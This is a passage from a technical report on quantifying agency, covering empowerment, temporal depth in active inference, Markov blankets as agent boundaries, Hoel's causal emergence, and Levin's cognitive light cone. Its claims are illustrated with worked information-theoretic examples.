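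Empowerment values also depend on how the researcher describes the observations. In the version of the maze that comes with pymdp, a software package for active inference, the observations include the agent's position, so every action has a distinct result and empowerment is at its maximum from the first step. Wilson and colleagues point this out, and designed their simpler maze partly to avoid it. They suggest calculating empowerment only over observations the agent has preferences about, which would make the measure depend on those preferences.

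An appendix to *Sophisticated Inference* derives a more general link. For systems that settle into a steady state, free energy equals risk minus the mutual information between the agent's policies and the final states. Friston and colleagues call this mutual information "empowerment", but they calculate it for the policies the agent is likely to follow, so it is effective empowerment rather than channel capacity.

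### Temporal depth as a horizon of concern

One could treat temporal depth as the furthest point in time that matters to an agent. In *Am I Self-Conscious?*, Friston (2018) reserves the word "agent" for systems with temporally thick models. He argues that a virus responds adaptively, but a vegan can simulate several futures and select among them.

A designed agent's planning depth is a parameter that can be read from its code, but it may not match the distance to the agent's goals. In the 64-location maze, a simulated rat had to reach the centre while avoiding places that gave mild shocks. When it planned one or three moves ahead, it got stuck behind a barrier close to the centre. When it planned four moves ahead, it followed the shortest route, which took eight moves. It could pursue a goal more than four moves away because it started with preferences that grew stronger towards the centre.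 If those preferences had instead reflected the length of the safe route from each place, planning one move ahead would have been enough.

An agent with a long horizon may not care about everything within it. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) distinguishes the time horizon, the moment at which an agent evaluates outcomes, from temporal preference, how much the value of outcomes depends on when they occur. An agent could plan a hundred steps ahead and be indifferent to everything after the tenth. The search can also miss events within the horizon. With the cutoff of 1 in 16, it would leave out a disaster that had a 5% chance of happening on the next move.

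Researchers can't read the parameter directly in an animal, so they have to infer it from behaviour using a model they have chosen. In the T-maze with the unpleasant cue, a rat that visits the cue seems to be planning two moves ahead. But a rat that plans only one move ahead and has an inborn liking for the cue, worth 2 bits, would give the cue the same score of −1.5 and make the same first move. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to intervene, for example by letting the rat learn that the maze no longer contains food. Only the two-move planner would then stop visiting the cue. Behaviour that looks planned may also need no planning. For example, *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* reproduces handwriting with a simulation that uses only reflexes.

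Friston suggests that how long a system takes to return to the same state is an observable sign of its depth. He has a latte in the park every morning and attends midnight mass every Christmas, whereas a virus has no such yearly routine. A long return time can't be enough to show depth, since Halley's comet returns about every 76 years without planning anything.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) object more broadly in *A Matter of Time* that fitting the kind of probabilistic description that free-energy theories use doesn't show that a system has norms of its own. Pendulums, power grids and candles may all fit such a description. In their view, agency requires an organization that regenerates itself and can fail, and active inference is only a modelling tool.

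Defenders can answer that temporal depth excludes such cases. Friston accepts that natural selection is a process of inference, but argues that it minimizes only present surprise, not the surprise expected under alternative actions. Requiring temporal depth narrows the class of agents considerably. It also means that calling a system an agent requires showing that it compares possible futures, which is hard to show by observing an organism.

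Another defence is that the theory needs only an "as if" reading. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) states that an agent "will appear to" have beliefs about itself and a sense of purpose. On this reading, temporal depth is a parameter of the model that best accounts for the behaviour, and researchers can estimate it like any other. Wilson and colleagues describe how computational psychiatry already does this by building models that reproduce the symptoms of a disorder and identifying the parameters responsible. They add that the method assumes the model is a plausible map of the real causes. If two models of different depth predict an animal's behaviour equally well, the "as if" reading gives no reason to call either depth correct.

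Temporal depth also differs from influence, because an agent with no power to act can still have a deep model. The agent caught in an arm of the T-maze could plan a thousand steps ahead and still have zero empowerment. Friston mentions studies that come close to a human example, in which researchers ask patients in minimally conscious states to imagine playing tennis. A patient who can do so may represent a long sequence of possible actions while being unable to carry out any of them. This is consistent with his theory, which links temporal thickness to the level of consciousness and not to what a person can change.

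## Markov blankets as a measure of an agent's spatial extent

All the measures so far need a line between the agent and its environment, which the researcher has had to draw. A Markov blanket could supply that line, because the inside and outside are independent once the blanket is known:

$$I(\text{inside};\,\text{outside} \mid \text{blanket}) = 0$$

If researchers could find such a set from data, they would no longer need to choose the boundary by eye. When the variables have positions, as the molecules of a cell do, the inside and its blanket occupy a region with a measurable size.

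### Pearl's blanket: a burglar alarm

Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 for reasoning with networks of probabilities. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021) explains them with a version of one of his examples. A burglar or a cat can cause movement in a house, which sets off an alarm. A power surge can also set it off. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, phone the owner when they hear the alarm, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent.

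The blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. For John's call, the blanket is the alarm and his tinnitus. Once we know both, learning about the burglar or Gloria's call doesn't improve our estimate of whether he will phone. For the movement, the blanket is the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the surge.

The surge belongs in the blanket because it is another possible explanation for the alarm. Suppose movement and surges each occur on one night in ten, independently, and either one always sets off the alarm. When the alarm rings, the chance that there was movement is 53%, but it drops back to 10% if the owner learns that there was a surge.

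Pearl's blankets save computation because a program that estimates one variable can ignore everything outside that variable's blanket. A blanket need not form a boundary in space. For example, the surge is in the movement's blanket even though it may start many kilometres from the house.

### Friston's blanket: a boundary around a living system

In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) used Markov blankets to separate a living system from its surroundings. He argued that if parts of a system interact only over short distances, distant parts must be conditionally independent, which creates a blanket between inside and outside. The blanket has sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside.

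These match the variables in the loop of actions and observations, with $S$ outside, $M$ inside, and $O$ and $A$ forming the blanket. Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020), in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, write the condition as four equations for how fast each group changes. In this report's letters, with a dot for the rate of change and $\omega$ for random noise, they are:

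$$\dot S = f_S(S,O,A)+\omega_S \qquad\qquad \dot O = f_O(S,O,A)+\omega_O$$

$$\dot A = f_A(O,A,M)+\omega_A \qquad\qquad \dot M = f_M(O,A,M)+\omega_M$$

$M$ does not appear in the equations for $S$ and $O$, and $S$ does not appear in those for $A$ and $M$. In *E. coli*, the receptors would be sensory states and the flagella would be active states.

Having a Markov blanket does not make something an agent. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) describes two pendulum clocks hanging from the same movable beam. The clocks affect each other only through the beam, so the beam is a blanket between them. The paper reserves autonomy for systems that also have temporal depth.

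### Finding a blanket in a simulated soup

Friston illustrated his argument with a simulated "primordial soup" of particles moving through a viscous fluid. The particles exert short-range forces on one another, both Newtonian and electrochemical, except that a third of them exert no electrochemical force. Bruineberg and colleagues reconstruct how he found the blanket:

1. Run the simulation until the particles settle, then record which particles affect which others electrochemically.
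2. Select the eight most densely connected particles as the inside.
3. Apply Pearl's rule. The blanket consists of the particles that affect those eight, the particles they affect, and any others that affect the same particles as they do.
4. Treat all remaining particles as the outside.
5. Divide the blanket into sensory particles, which the outside affects, and active particles, which it doesn't.

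The blanket formed a ring around the eight inner particles, much like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the particles are densely packed and interact mostly over short distances. They also question why the method ignores the Newtonian forces, and whether the soup had settled. The choice of eight matters most for measuring extent, because starting with sixteen particles would normally give a larger object. The researcher therefore partly decides the object's size in advance.

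### From cells to groups

Blankets can contain other blankets. Kirchhoff and colleagues describe cells that form organs, organs that form organisms, and organisms that form social groups, each with its own blanket. A liver cell is therefore inside boundaries that are micrometres, centimetres and metres across. The definition of a blanket does not determine which boundary to use, so choosing the scale at which to describe an agent requires another criterion.

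Palacios and colleagues simulated how units at one level might form a unit at the next. Each of 16 identical cells could become an internal, active or sensory member of a larger group. Its type determined which of three chemical signals it secreted, and the signals weakened exponentially with distance. All the cells started with the same expectations about which types should sense which others. For example, internal and sensory cells should not sense each other. Each cell then inferred its own type from the signals it received and moved to where those signals best matched its expectations.

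The cells arranged themselves with internal ones in the middle, active ones around them and sensory ones on the outside. Palacios and colleagues had not specified the cells' positions or the number of each type, but they had given every cell the expectation that it belonged to a blanket. They say that hierarchy does not emerge in just any coupled system. The simulation shows that cells with suitable expectations can build a larger boundary, but it does not show that real organs arise this way.

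### Boundaries that move or exchange matter

The particles in Friston's soup kept the same roles once he had identified the blanket. Critics argued that blankets could not describe a living body, because it replaces its molecules, or a flame, because it keeps almost none of its matter from one moment to the next. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, reply that the blanket need not consist of the same matter over time.

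Their method gives each observed element, such as a point along a fuse, a label at every moment: object, boundary or environment. An element can change its label, but cannot switch directly between object and environment. Three small groups of hidden variables summarize the environment, the boundary and the object, and each element's behaviour depends only on the group that matches its label. With the groups in that order, the matrix that takes the hidden variables from one step to the next has the form:

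$$\begin{pmatrix} A_{11} & A_{12} & 0 \\ A_{21} & A_{22} & A_{23} \\ 0 & A_{32} & A_{33} \end{pmatrix}$$

The zeros in the corners prevent the environment and the object from affecting each other directly. The program alternates between estimating the labels and the hidden variables, and updates its rules of motion as it goes. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times for each case and kept the run with the highest score, which rewards accuracy and penalizes complexity.

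For a burning fuse, the program received the temperature, fuel and oxidizer at 200 points. It labelled the flame as the object, the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary, and everything else as the environment. When the flame went out, the object disappeared. A researcher could read the flame's length at each moment from the labels. Some runs instead labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object, but those runs scored lower.

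Two results were common for Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that knock one another back and forth. In the first, the object was whichever balls were moving, so it jumped from one side of the cradle to the other. In the second, the stationary balls were the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. An older method with fixed blankets found a single object centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved.

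The labels do not always mark a region of space. Beck and Ramstead also tracked a single point moving chaotically between two looping paths. The program labelled it "object" on one path and "environment" on the other, so the boundary separated phases of motion. In a simulated cell, when the membrane grew structures resembling flagella, the program gave it a new label, so anyone measuring the cell's size over time would have to combine the two labels manually.

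Allowing blankets to move greatly increases the number of candidates. Beck and Ramstead point out that every element has a blanket at every moment, so a blanket alone cannot pick out an object. They therefore prefer the labels that give the simplest description of the whole system. They claim only that these labels help with prediction and compression, not that they have any deeper reality. This version is not reliable for prediction, because it treats all motion as linear and assumes that the labels change independently of the object's behaviour.

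### When missing connections do not make a blanket

Friston's argument relies on inferring that if the inside and outside have no direct connection, they should be independent given the states between them. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), Biehl, Pollock and Kanai objected that this kind of argument needs further assumptions. Bruineberg and colleagues note that Friston and colleagues have since included some of these assumptions in their theory.

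In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022), Aguilera and colleagues asked how many systems meet the principle's conditions. Beck and Ramstead, who defend the principle, accept that its steady-state version covers only objects that interact sparsely or weakly with their surroundings. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) traces part of the problem to Pearl's networks, which contain no loops, whereas an agent that acts on what it senses is always in a loop.

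The earlier row of lamps, in which each lamp copies its left-hand neighbour with a 10% chance of error, shows how the step can fail even without a loop. Suppose the row has four lamps and starts with the faulty lamp, which nobody touches. The first lamp is the inside, the second is the blanket, and the third and fourth are the outside. The inside and outside have no direct connection. But in a photograph taken after the row has run for a long time, the outside still provides 0.037 bits about the first lamp, even when the second lamp's state is known. This is because the second lamp is only an imperfect record of the first lamp's previous state, and the other two add evidence about the first lamp's earlier states.

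One reply is to define the blanket over whole histories instead of a single moment, as Beck and Ramstead do. This works exactly for the lamps, because the histories of the first lamp and the outer lamps are independent given the second lamp's full history. That independence follows from the wiring, though, so researchers still have to know or infer which parts affect which.

Another reply to the charge that blankets are rare is to weaken the requirement and accept "soft blankets", which let some information through. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites a proof that the probability of finding a soft blanket between parts of a system approaches 1 as the number of variables grows. But this makes blankets less useful for finding agents, because if almost every large system has soft blankets, finding one shows very little about what it surrounds.

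### How much leakage to allow

Real boundaries leak, and finite data never give exact independence, so in practice a researcher accepts a blanket if the remaining information is below some tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$I(\text{inside};\,\text{outside} \mid \text{blanket}) \le \varepsilon$$

In photographs of the row of lamps, the measured size of the "agent" depends on this choice:

| Lamps in the blanket | Leakage in bits | Length of agent and blanket |
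|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.037 | 2 lamps |
| Second and third | 0.007 | 3 lamps |
| Second, third and fourth | 0 | 4 lamps |

With a tolerance of 0.05 bits, the agent and its blanket are together two lamps long. With 0.01 bits they are three lamps long, and with 0.001 bits they fill the whole row. With a tolerance of 1 bit, any single lamp would qualify as an agent without a blanket, because a lamp can share at most 1 bit of information.

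A threshold on connections has a similar effect. In the simulation by Palacios and colleagues, the strength of a signal at distance $d$ is proportional to $e^{-d}$. Ignoring signals below a tenth of full strength leaves each cell connected to others within 2.3 units of distance, while a threshold of a hundredth doubles that to 4.6. Bruineberg and colleagues criticize Friston's soup for this, since a different threshold would have given a very different map of connections.

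A strict tolerance can also merge agents that we would normally count separately. If researchers record two people's movements but not their phone calls, the movements may remain related even after accounting for everything else recorded. A strict test would then treat the pair as one agent. Recording the calls could separate them again, so the result depends on which variables are recorded as well as on the tolerance.

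### A boundary in the model or in the world

This dependence on variables is central to the critique by Bruineberg and colleagues. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which supposedly mark real boundaries. In their view, researchers have first treated blankets as features of a model, like the contour lines on a map, and then as real boundaries, like the mountains the map shows, without justifying the change.

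They use the knee-jerk reflex as an example. A doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's brain can activate neurons in the patient's spine, which then make the leg move. If the brain's command is the inside, the spinal neurons are its effect and the hammer is another cause of that effect, so by Pearl's rule the hammer is part of the patient's blanket. If the spinal neurons are the inside instead, the hammer is still in the blanket, and so is a kick from someone else that moves the same leg.

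The boundary depends on how detailed the model is. The hammer actually strikes a tendon, and adding the tendon and the muscle to the model moves the hammer out of the blanket. Still finer detail could move the boundary further inwards, until it reached the chemicals at the nearest synapse. The available data also limit the detail, since brain scans that average over many neurons cannot reveal a blanket around one of them.

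Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, rejects the distinction between the two kinds of blanket. He argues that a blanket is the same object in a static network and in a changing system, just as 1 is the same number whether it is treated as a whole number, with nothing between it and 2, or as a real number, with infinitely many numbers between them. He also defends an instrumentalist reading, in which scientific models are useful fictions. On this reading, researchers can draw a boundary, test how well the resulting model explains the data, and improve it.

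This defence gives up part of the original ambition. In a 2019 paper that Bruineberg and colleagues quote, Ramstead and others had called their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "ontological" and spoken of letting biological systems "carve out their own boundaries". Bruineberg and colleagues find the instrumentalist position less problematic but also less interesting. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, see a continuum between the two readings. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, which Levin co-wrote, treats the boundary as an abstract construct, not a physical surface, and the separation of system and environment as dependent on how one describes them.

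For measurement, the instrumentalist reading is probably enough. Two laboratories that use the same variables, tolerance and method should find the same boundary, whatever its philosophical status. Comparing a cell with a company is much harder, because they share no variables and have no obvious equivalent level of detail.

### Sticks and servers

Tools are a test case for the measure because people can pick them up and put them down. Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that an organism's blanket can extend beyond its body to include parts of its surroundings. Suppose someone feels the ground with a stick. The brain affects the ground only through the hand, and the hand only through the stick. The hand is therefore a blanket between the brain and everything beyond the hand, and the stick is a blanket between the person and the ground. The tip alone can also be the blanket, with the rest of the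 stick inside it. All three choices satisfy the definition, given the full histories of the parts involved.

This supports the argument in *There is no "inference within a model"*, a commentary on the critique by Bruineberg and colleagues, that neither Pearl's nor Friston's blankets can settle whether the mind extends beyond the body. A preference for simple descriptions might at least favor one boundary over another. In Newton's cradle, Beck and Ramstead's program always gave the same label to balls that moved together. It might similarly label a stick as part of the person while it is firmly held, but not once it is lying on the floor.

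If a program keeps its records on a rented server in another country, whether the records can be inside its boundary depends on who else has access to them. If only the program can read or change them, they can be inside, and the agent then occupies two places with nothing of its own in between, so its width in kilometres would mean very little. If other users can edit the records directly, the records can't be inside, because an inside variable may interact with the outside only through the blanket, but they could still be part of the blanket. A technician who opens the records once a year would create a small leak, and whether the records remain inside would depend on the tolerance.

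Even a well-chosen boundary does not show how much influence an agent has beyond it. Two sailors of the same size have the same spatial extent, even if one can radio a ship 100 kilometres away for help and the other's radio is broken. To measure that difference, one has to choose an outcome beyond the boundary and calculate a quantity such as empowerment.

The position of the boundary then affects the result, as it does with the enzyme and motor in *E. coli*. Suppose a person uses a stick to press the "on" and "off" buttons of the faulty lamp, and the stick hits the wrong button one time in ten. If the stick is part of the agent, the action is the stick's contact with a button, and the agent has 0.531 bits of empowerment over the lamp. If the stick is outside the agent, the action is the movement of the hand, and empowerment falls to 0.320 bits because the stick's errors add to the lamp's.

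## Effective information and the scale at which an agent acts as a cause

Even with a well-placed boundary, we still have to choose how finely to describe what is inside it. The person who presses the lamp's buttons with a stick can be described as molecules, as cells or as a single human being, all within the same skin. Any measure built from the probabilities of states needs a list of states, and these descriptions give very different lists.

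A less detailed description of a system sometimes explains its causes and effects better than a more detailed one. Erik Hoel's *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. Someone who knew the state of every particle in the room could predict the reading, but many other arrangements of the particles would have produced it too, so the room's temperature was necessary for the reading and the exact arrangement was not. Hoel's theory of causal emergence is a way to find the level of description at which causes and effects are most tightly linked. That level might indicate whether to treat an agent as many cells or as one whole.

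### Determinism and degeneracy

The theory originally relied on effective information, a measure that Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns developed in the early 2000s in connection with a theory of consciousness. An experimenter puts a system into each of its $n$ possible states equally often and records which state follows. Effective information is the mutual information between the two:

$$EI = I(\hat{S}_t;\,S_{t+1}) \qquad \text{with} \qquad p(\hat{s}_t) = \frac{1}{n}$$

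If nobody touches the faulty lamp after the experimenter sets it, its effective information is 0.531 bits, the same as the lagged influence after one step.

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, splits the measure into two parts:

$$\text{determinism} = 1 - \frac{H(S_{t+1} \mid \hat{S}_t)}{\log_2 n} \qquad\qquad \text{degeneracy} = 1 - \frac{H(S_{t+1})}{\log_2 n}$$

$$EI = \log_2 n \times (\text{determinism} - \text{degeneracy})$$

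Determinism is 1 if each state always leads to one particular successor, and 0 if each state is equally likely to lead to any state. Degeneracy is 1 if all states lead to the same successor, and 0 if all successors are equally likely when averaged over the starting states. Hoel calls determinism minus degeneracy the system's effectiveness. A machine that always returns to the same state is perfectly predictable, but its effective information is zero because setting its state makes no difference to what follows.

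### Four states described as two

Hoel's simplest example has four states. Each of the first three leads to any of those three with equal probability, and the fourth always leads to itself.

If the experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time, each state also comes next a quarter of the time, so the entropy of the outcome is 2 bits. After the experimenter sets one of the first three states, $\log_2 3 = 1.585$ bits of uncertainty remain about the next state. After the fourth, the next state is certain. The average remaining uncertainty is three quarters of 1.585, or 1.19 bits, so effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

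Now suppose the experimenter treats the first three states as one. Setting this merged state means choosing one of its three members at random, and the system then always stays within the group. The fourth state always leads back to itself. Each of the two states now has a single successor, different from the other's, so effective information is 1 bit. Hoel calls such a gain, here 0.19 bits, causal emergence.

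| Description | Determinism | Degeneracy | Effective information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate states | 0.406 | 0 | 0.811 |
| First two merged | 0.614 | 0.034 | 0.918 |
| First three merged | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All four merged | – | – | 0 |

Merging lowers the highest possible score, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two. But it also removes distinctions that the system immediately scrambles. Setting the first state instead of the second has no effect on what happens next, so the choice between them carries no information. Hoel compares the coarse description to an error-correcting code. Sending 12 binary digits by setting the four-state system would take six steps and probably produce many errors. With the two-state description, the message would take twelve steps and arrive without errors.

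The gap between the two descriptions widens as the random group grows. If seven states lead at random to one another and an eighth leads to itself, the detailed description scores 0.54 bits. With 999 states in the random group, it scores 0.01 bits, while the two-state description still scores 1 bit.

Causal emergence can also occur without randomness. Hoel describes a network of six logic gates, each of which outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. Its determinism is 1, but many of its 64 states lead to the same successor, so its degeneracy is 0.59 and its effective information is 2.43 bits. A coarser description with eight states has no degeneracy, and its effective information is 3 bits, the maximum for eight states.

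### Searching for the best scale

In principle, one finds the best scale by trying every way of grouping the states, calculating the transition probabilities between groups and comparing the scores. There are 15 ways to group four states, 4,140 ways to group eight and about 52 trillion ways to group twenty.

Most ways of grouping a system's states are useless. In a six-state example from *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025), the detailed description has an effectiveness of 0.63. Merging the states into well-chosen pairs raises it to 0.84, while another grouping into the same number of states lowers it to 0.13. For larger systems, Jansma and Hoel use a greedy search, which repeatedly explores promising merges instead of listing every grouping. They applied it to networks of 40 states, but even a modest model of a cell would have far more. The method also assumes that researchers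 know every transition probability.

### Uniform interventions and the best interventions

Empowerment uses the most informative distribution of actions, while effective information fixes a uniform distribution over the system's states. This difference accounts for the entire gain in the four-state example. The experimenter sets the fourth state a quarter of the time in the detailed description, but half the time in the coarse one, which leaves a sixth of the time for each of the other three states. With those same frequencies, the detailed description also carries exactly 1 bit, which is the capacity of the channel.

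A coarse description can never have a higher channel capacity than the detailed one, because every coarse intervention is a mixture of detailed interventions and grouping the outcomes cannot add information. Hoel accepts that channel capacity is an upper limit on effective information, and describes the choice of scale as one way of "warping" the uniform distribution over interventions towards the one that achieves capacity. In one of his examples, effective information approached the capacity as he allowed more kinds of modelling choice, such as leaving some parts out of the model or fixing their starting state.

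Empowerment measures what the agent could do, and describing the agent more coarsely cannot increase it. Researchers use effective information to compare ways of describing the agent's own states. The experimenter chooses the interventions, which include setting the agent to states it could never put itself into. Effective information could help researchers choose the variables for an empowerment calculation, but it doesn't measure how far the agent's influence extends.

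### Objections

Critics, including the philosophers Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee in 2022, have objected to the uniform distribution because it depends on how the researcher lists the states. Suppose a better instrument shows that the fourth state in Hoel's example is really three states, each of which leads at random to any of the three. The detailed description now has six states in two groups of three and scores $\log_2 6 - \log_2 3 = 1$ bit. The coarse description still scores 1 bit, so causal emergence has disappeared, although the system has not changed.

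A uniform distribution can also give weight to irrelevant possibilities. *Consilience in Causation* (2025), which Hoel co-wrote, repeats a classic example in which a friend forgets to water someone's plant and it dies. The plant would have lived if either the friend or the Queen of England had watered it, so treating all alternatives equally would make the Queen as responsible as the friend.

Merging states creates another problem when the states differ in their effects. Suppose the third state in Hoel's example leads to the fourth 30% of the time, while the first two never do. The two-state description still scores higher than the detailed one, at 0.76 bits compared with 0.69. It gives the merged state a 10% chance of leading to the fourth, but the actual chance is 30% for the third state and zero for the other two. An experimenter who always produced the merged state by setting the third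 state would therefore find three times the predicted rate.

In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, Joe Dewhurst (2020) questions whether a higher score means more causation. He argues that anyone who changes a system's coarse state also changes its detailed state, so there is only one intervention, described in two ways. He values effective information for identifying descriptions that make a system easier to predict and manipulate, but does not think it shows that the whole has causal powers beyond those of its parts. Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, similarly found little in one of Hoel's essays that "the world's most orthodox reductionist would disagree with".

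The comparison with channel capacity supports Dewhurst's reading. The detailed description of the four-state system already contains the full bit of influence, and merging the states makes that influence easier to find. An agent's reach therefore does not grow when we describe it as a whole.

### Hoel's replies

Hoel defends the uniform distribution with the example of a light switch. To test whether a switch controls a bulb, we compare "up" with "down" and give them equal weight, regardless of how many arrangements of atoms correspond to each. Jansma and Hoel liken this to a randomized trial at every scale. The argument is persuasive for a switch, because we already know its two positions, but weaker when the aim is to discover the right states. The detailed description also gets a uniform distribution, so its score depends on how finely someone has divided the states.

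*Consilience in Causation* tests whether causal emergence appears only when causation is measured with effective information. It compares a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. Nearly all combine sufficiency (how likely the effect is, given the cause) and necessity (how unlikely the effect is without it), and several of the measures are identical. The test system had 16 states in two groups of eight, and always moved from one group to the other. The paper varied the noise and overlap within the groups and chose interventions in three ways: uniformly, only from states similar to the current one, and in proportion to how often the system visits each state without intervention.

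Every measure showed causal emergence in some conditions, mostly when the detailed description was noisy or many states had the same effects. The main exception was average effective information under the third distribution, where it equals ordinary mutual information and cannot rise when states are merged. The paper discounts this exception, arguing that mutual information is not a proper measure of causation. In deterministic systems, the detailed description usually scored higher.

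These results make it unlikely that causal emergence is a quirk of one formula. But measures that share the same two ingredients are likely to agree, so agreement among a dozen of them is much weaker evidence than a dozen independent confirmations. The test system's coarse description was also guaranteed to be perfectly predictable. Nor does the agreement answer Dewhurst's objection, since the measures could all be measuring how good an explanation is rather than causation.

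Hoel also notes that if every state of the physical world had exactly one successor and one predecessor, a coarse description would have no uncertainty to remove, and causal emergence would be impossible at the most detailed level. He regards whether the world is like this as an open question about physics. Researchers who study cells or brains never work at that level, so their models contain noise and overlap either way.

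### Causal emergence 2.0

The 2025 revision replaces effective information with a score between 0 and 1, which for a whole system is the effectiveness from the original theory:

$$CP = \text{determinism} + (1 - \text{degeneracy}) - 1$$

The letters stand for "causal primitives". Without the factor $\log_2 n$, a description no longer scores higher simply by having more states. In the version of the four-state example where the fourth state is really three states, the detailed description scores 0.39 and the coarse one 1, a gain of 0.61. With the original four states, the gain is 0.59. The revised theory gives nearly the same answer in both cases, while effective information shows causal emergence only with the original four states. Hoel makes the same point with eight states in two groups of four, where effective information shows no emergence.

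The revised score has a cost for measuring influence, because a reliable two-way switch and a reliable dial with 256 settings both score 1. It can also favour a different scale. Consider a pair of lamps, one that keeps its state forever and one that flips with probability 0.1 at each step. The detailed description covers both lamps, and the coarse one ignores the faulty lamp:

| Steps after setting the lamps | Detailed $EI$ in bits | Coarse $EI$ in bits | Detailed $CP$ | Coarse $CP$ |
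|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.531 | 1 | 0.766 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.008 | 1 | 0.504 | 1 |

Effective information always favours the detailed description, but after ten steps the difference is less than a hundredth of a bit. The revised score favours the coarse description from the start. Only the coarse state lasts, so someone interested in long-term effects loses almost nothing by ignoring the faulty lamp.

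Hoel's revision also deals with merged states that have different effects. He starts a simulated walker in each possible state, follows it for five steps and rejects any grouping that predicts its movements differently from the detailed description. This would exclude the misleading two-state description in which the third state sometimes leads to the fourth. Jansma and Hoel later dropped the check. They reported that it made no significant difference to their results but did not show the data.

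The largest change is that the theory no longer selects a single scale. In *I figured out how to engineer emergence*, Hoel explains that selecting only one had bothered him, because we can usefully describe a computer by its circuits, its machine code or its operating system. Jansma and Hoel credit each grouping with how much its score exceeds the best score among the finer groupings it contains. In a system of five states, only five of the 52 possible groupings received any credit. The most went to the one that grouped the states by role: one state where the system could start, two that it cycled between, and two where it could end up.

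They also built systems in which only one of 877 descriptions contributed anything beyond those below it, and others in which the contributions were spread over many levels. If living agents resemble the second kind, the question of whether the cell or the organism is the real cause may have no single answer, much as the nested boundaries of cells and organs gave no single size.

### A definition based on synergy

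Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, proposed a rival definition of emergence that does not require choosing in advance how to group states. It relies on synergy, the information that several parts provide only in combination. *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* explains that an emergent feature, under this definition, must carry synergistic information about the system's future.

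Suppose two lamps change at random at every step, except that if they match they always continue to match, and if they differ they always continue to differ. The state of one lamp gives no information about the future of the pair, but the states of both give one bit, which is whether the lamps will match. Rosas and colleagues therefore count whether the lamps match as an emergent feature. There is no emergence as measured by effective information, because the detailed and coarse descriptions both score 1 bit. There is emergence under the revised theory, because the detailed description scores 0.5 and the coarse one scores 1.

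Hoel objects that this approach uses mutual information, which depends on how often the system visits each state. If researchers only ever saw the lamps match, the record would contain no information about the rule that keeps them matching. But researchers can apply the definition to recordings of systems they cannot set to arbitrary states, such as a human brain.

### Proteins and gene networks

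In the largest biological application, described in the review *Emergence* (2025), Brennan Klein and colleagues used effective information to analyse networks of more than eight million protein interactions in over 1,800 species. Causal emergence was generally greater in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* adds that the coarse networks had less degeneracy and less noise, which here includes uncertainty about which possible partner a protein will bind.

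The result suggests that groups of proteins are a more informative unit than single proteins, especially in multicellular species. It does not show that a multicellular organism acts as one agent. A map of possible bindings doesn't include the organism's behaviour or surroundings, and a coarse description of something that isn't an agent, such as the temperature of a room, could also score highly.

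In *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025) came closer to studying an agent. A gene regulatory network is a set of genes that increase or reduce one another's activity. They trained models of these networks by associative conditioning, the kind of learning by which Pavlov's dogs came to respond to a signal that had accompanied food. The training increased the models' causal emergence, which suggests that how much a network acts as a whole can depend on its history.

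A follow-up, *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models*, found stimuli that could erase such memories without changing the connections between genes, but the networks kept their gains in causal emergence. Their wiring alone would therefore not have shown how strongly they acted as a whole, and a network with a high causal emergence score did not necessarily still hold the memory that had produced it.

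## The cognitive light cone and the attempts to compute it

A high causal emergence score suggests that a system acts as a whole, but it doesn't show what the system's goals are. Levin's cognitive light cone compares agents by their goals. It began in 2019 as a diagram, and researchers have since tried to quantify it.

Levin drew an agent's boundary around the most distant events that it "can measure and attempts to regulate". In his diagram, the vertical axis is time, with the agent's present at the centre. The events it can remember are below, and the events it can anticipate are above. The horizontal axis represents all three dimensions of space. Each agent appears as a shape, and anything outside the shape is mentally inaccessible to that agent.

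His examples are a tick, a dog and a human. A tick has little memory or foresight and acts only on what is right next to it. A dog remembers a good deal but plans very little, and it cannot care about events several miles away or two weeks ahead. Humans have memories that last about a hundred years, anticipate events decades ahead and sometimes act on the scale of the planet or beyond.

Levin calls the diagram "semi-quantitative". It has axes but no procedure for finding where an agent's shape ends, so the figures for the dog vary. Elsewhere in the same paper, the dog's limits are next month and the adjacent town, while in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* they are two months and 100 miles. These figures are illustrations, not measurements, and Levin accepts that discovering an unfamiliar agent's goals takes empirical work.

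The name comes from relativity, where the future light cone of an event contains everything a signal from it could reach at or below the speed of light. That cone starts as a point and widens with time, whereas Levin's is widest at the present and narrows towards the past and the future, because memory and prediction become less reliable further from now. Levin's cone also has no equivalent of the speed of light to fix its edges, so nobody can derive an agent's cone from a general law.

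### From what an agent can affect to what it wants

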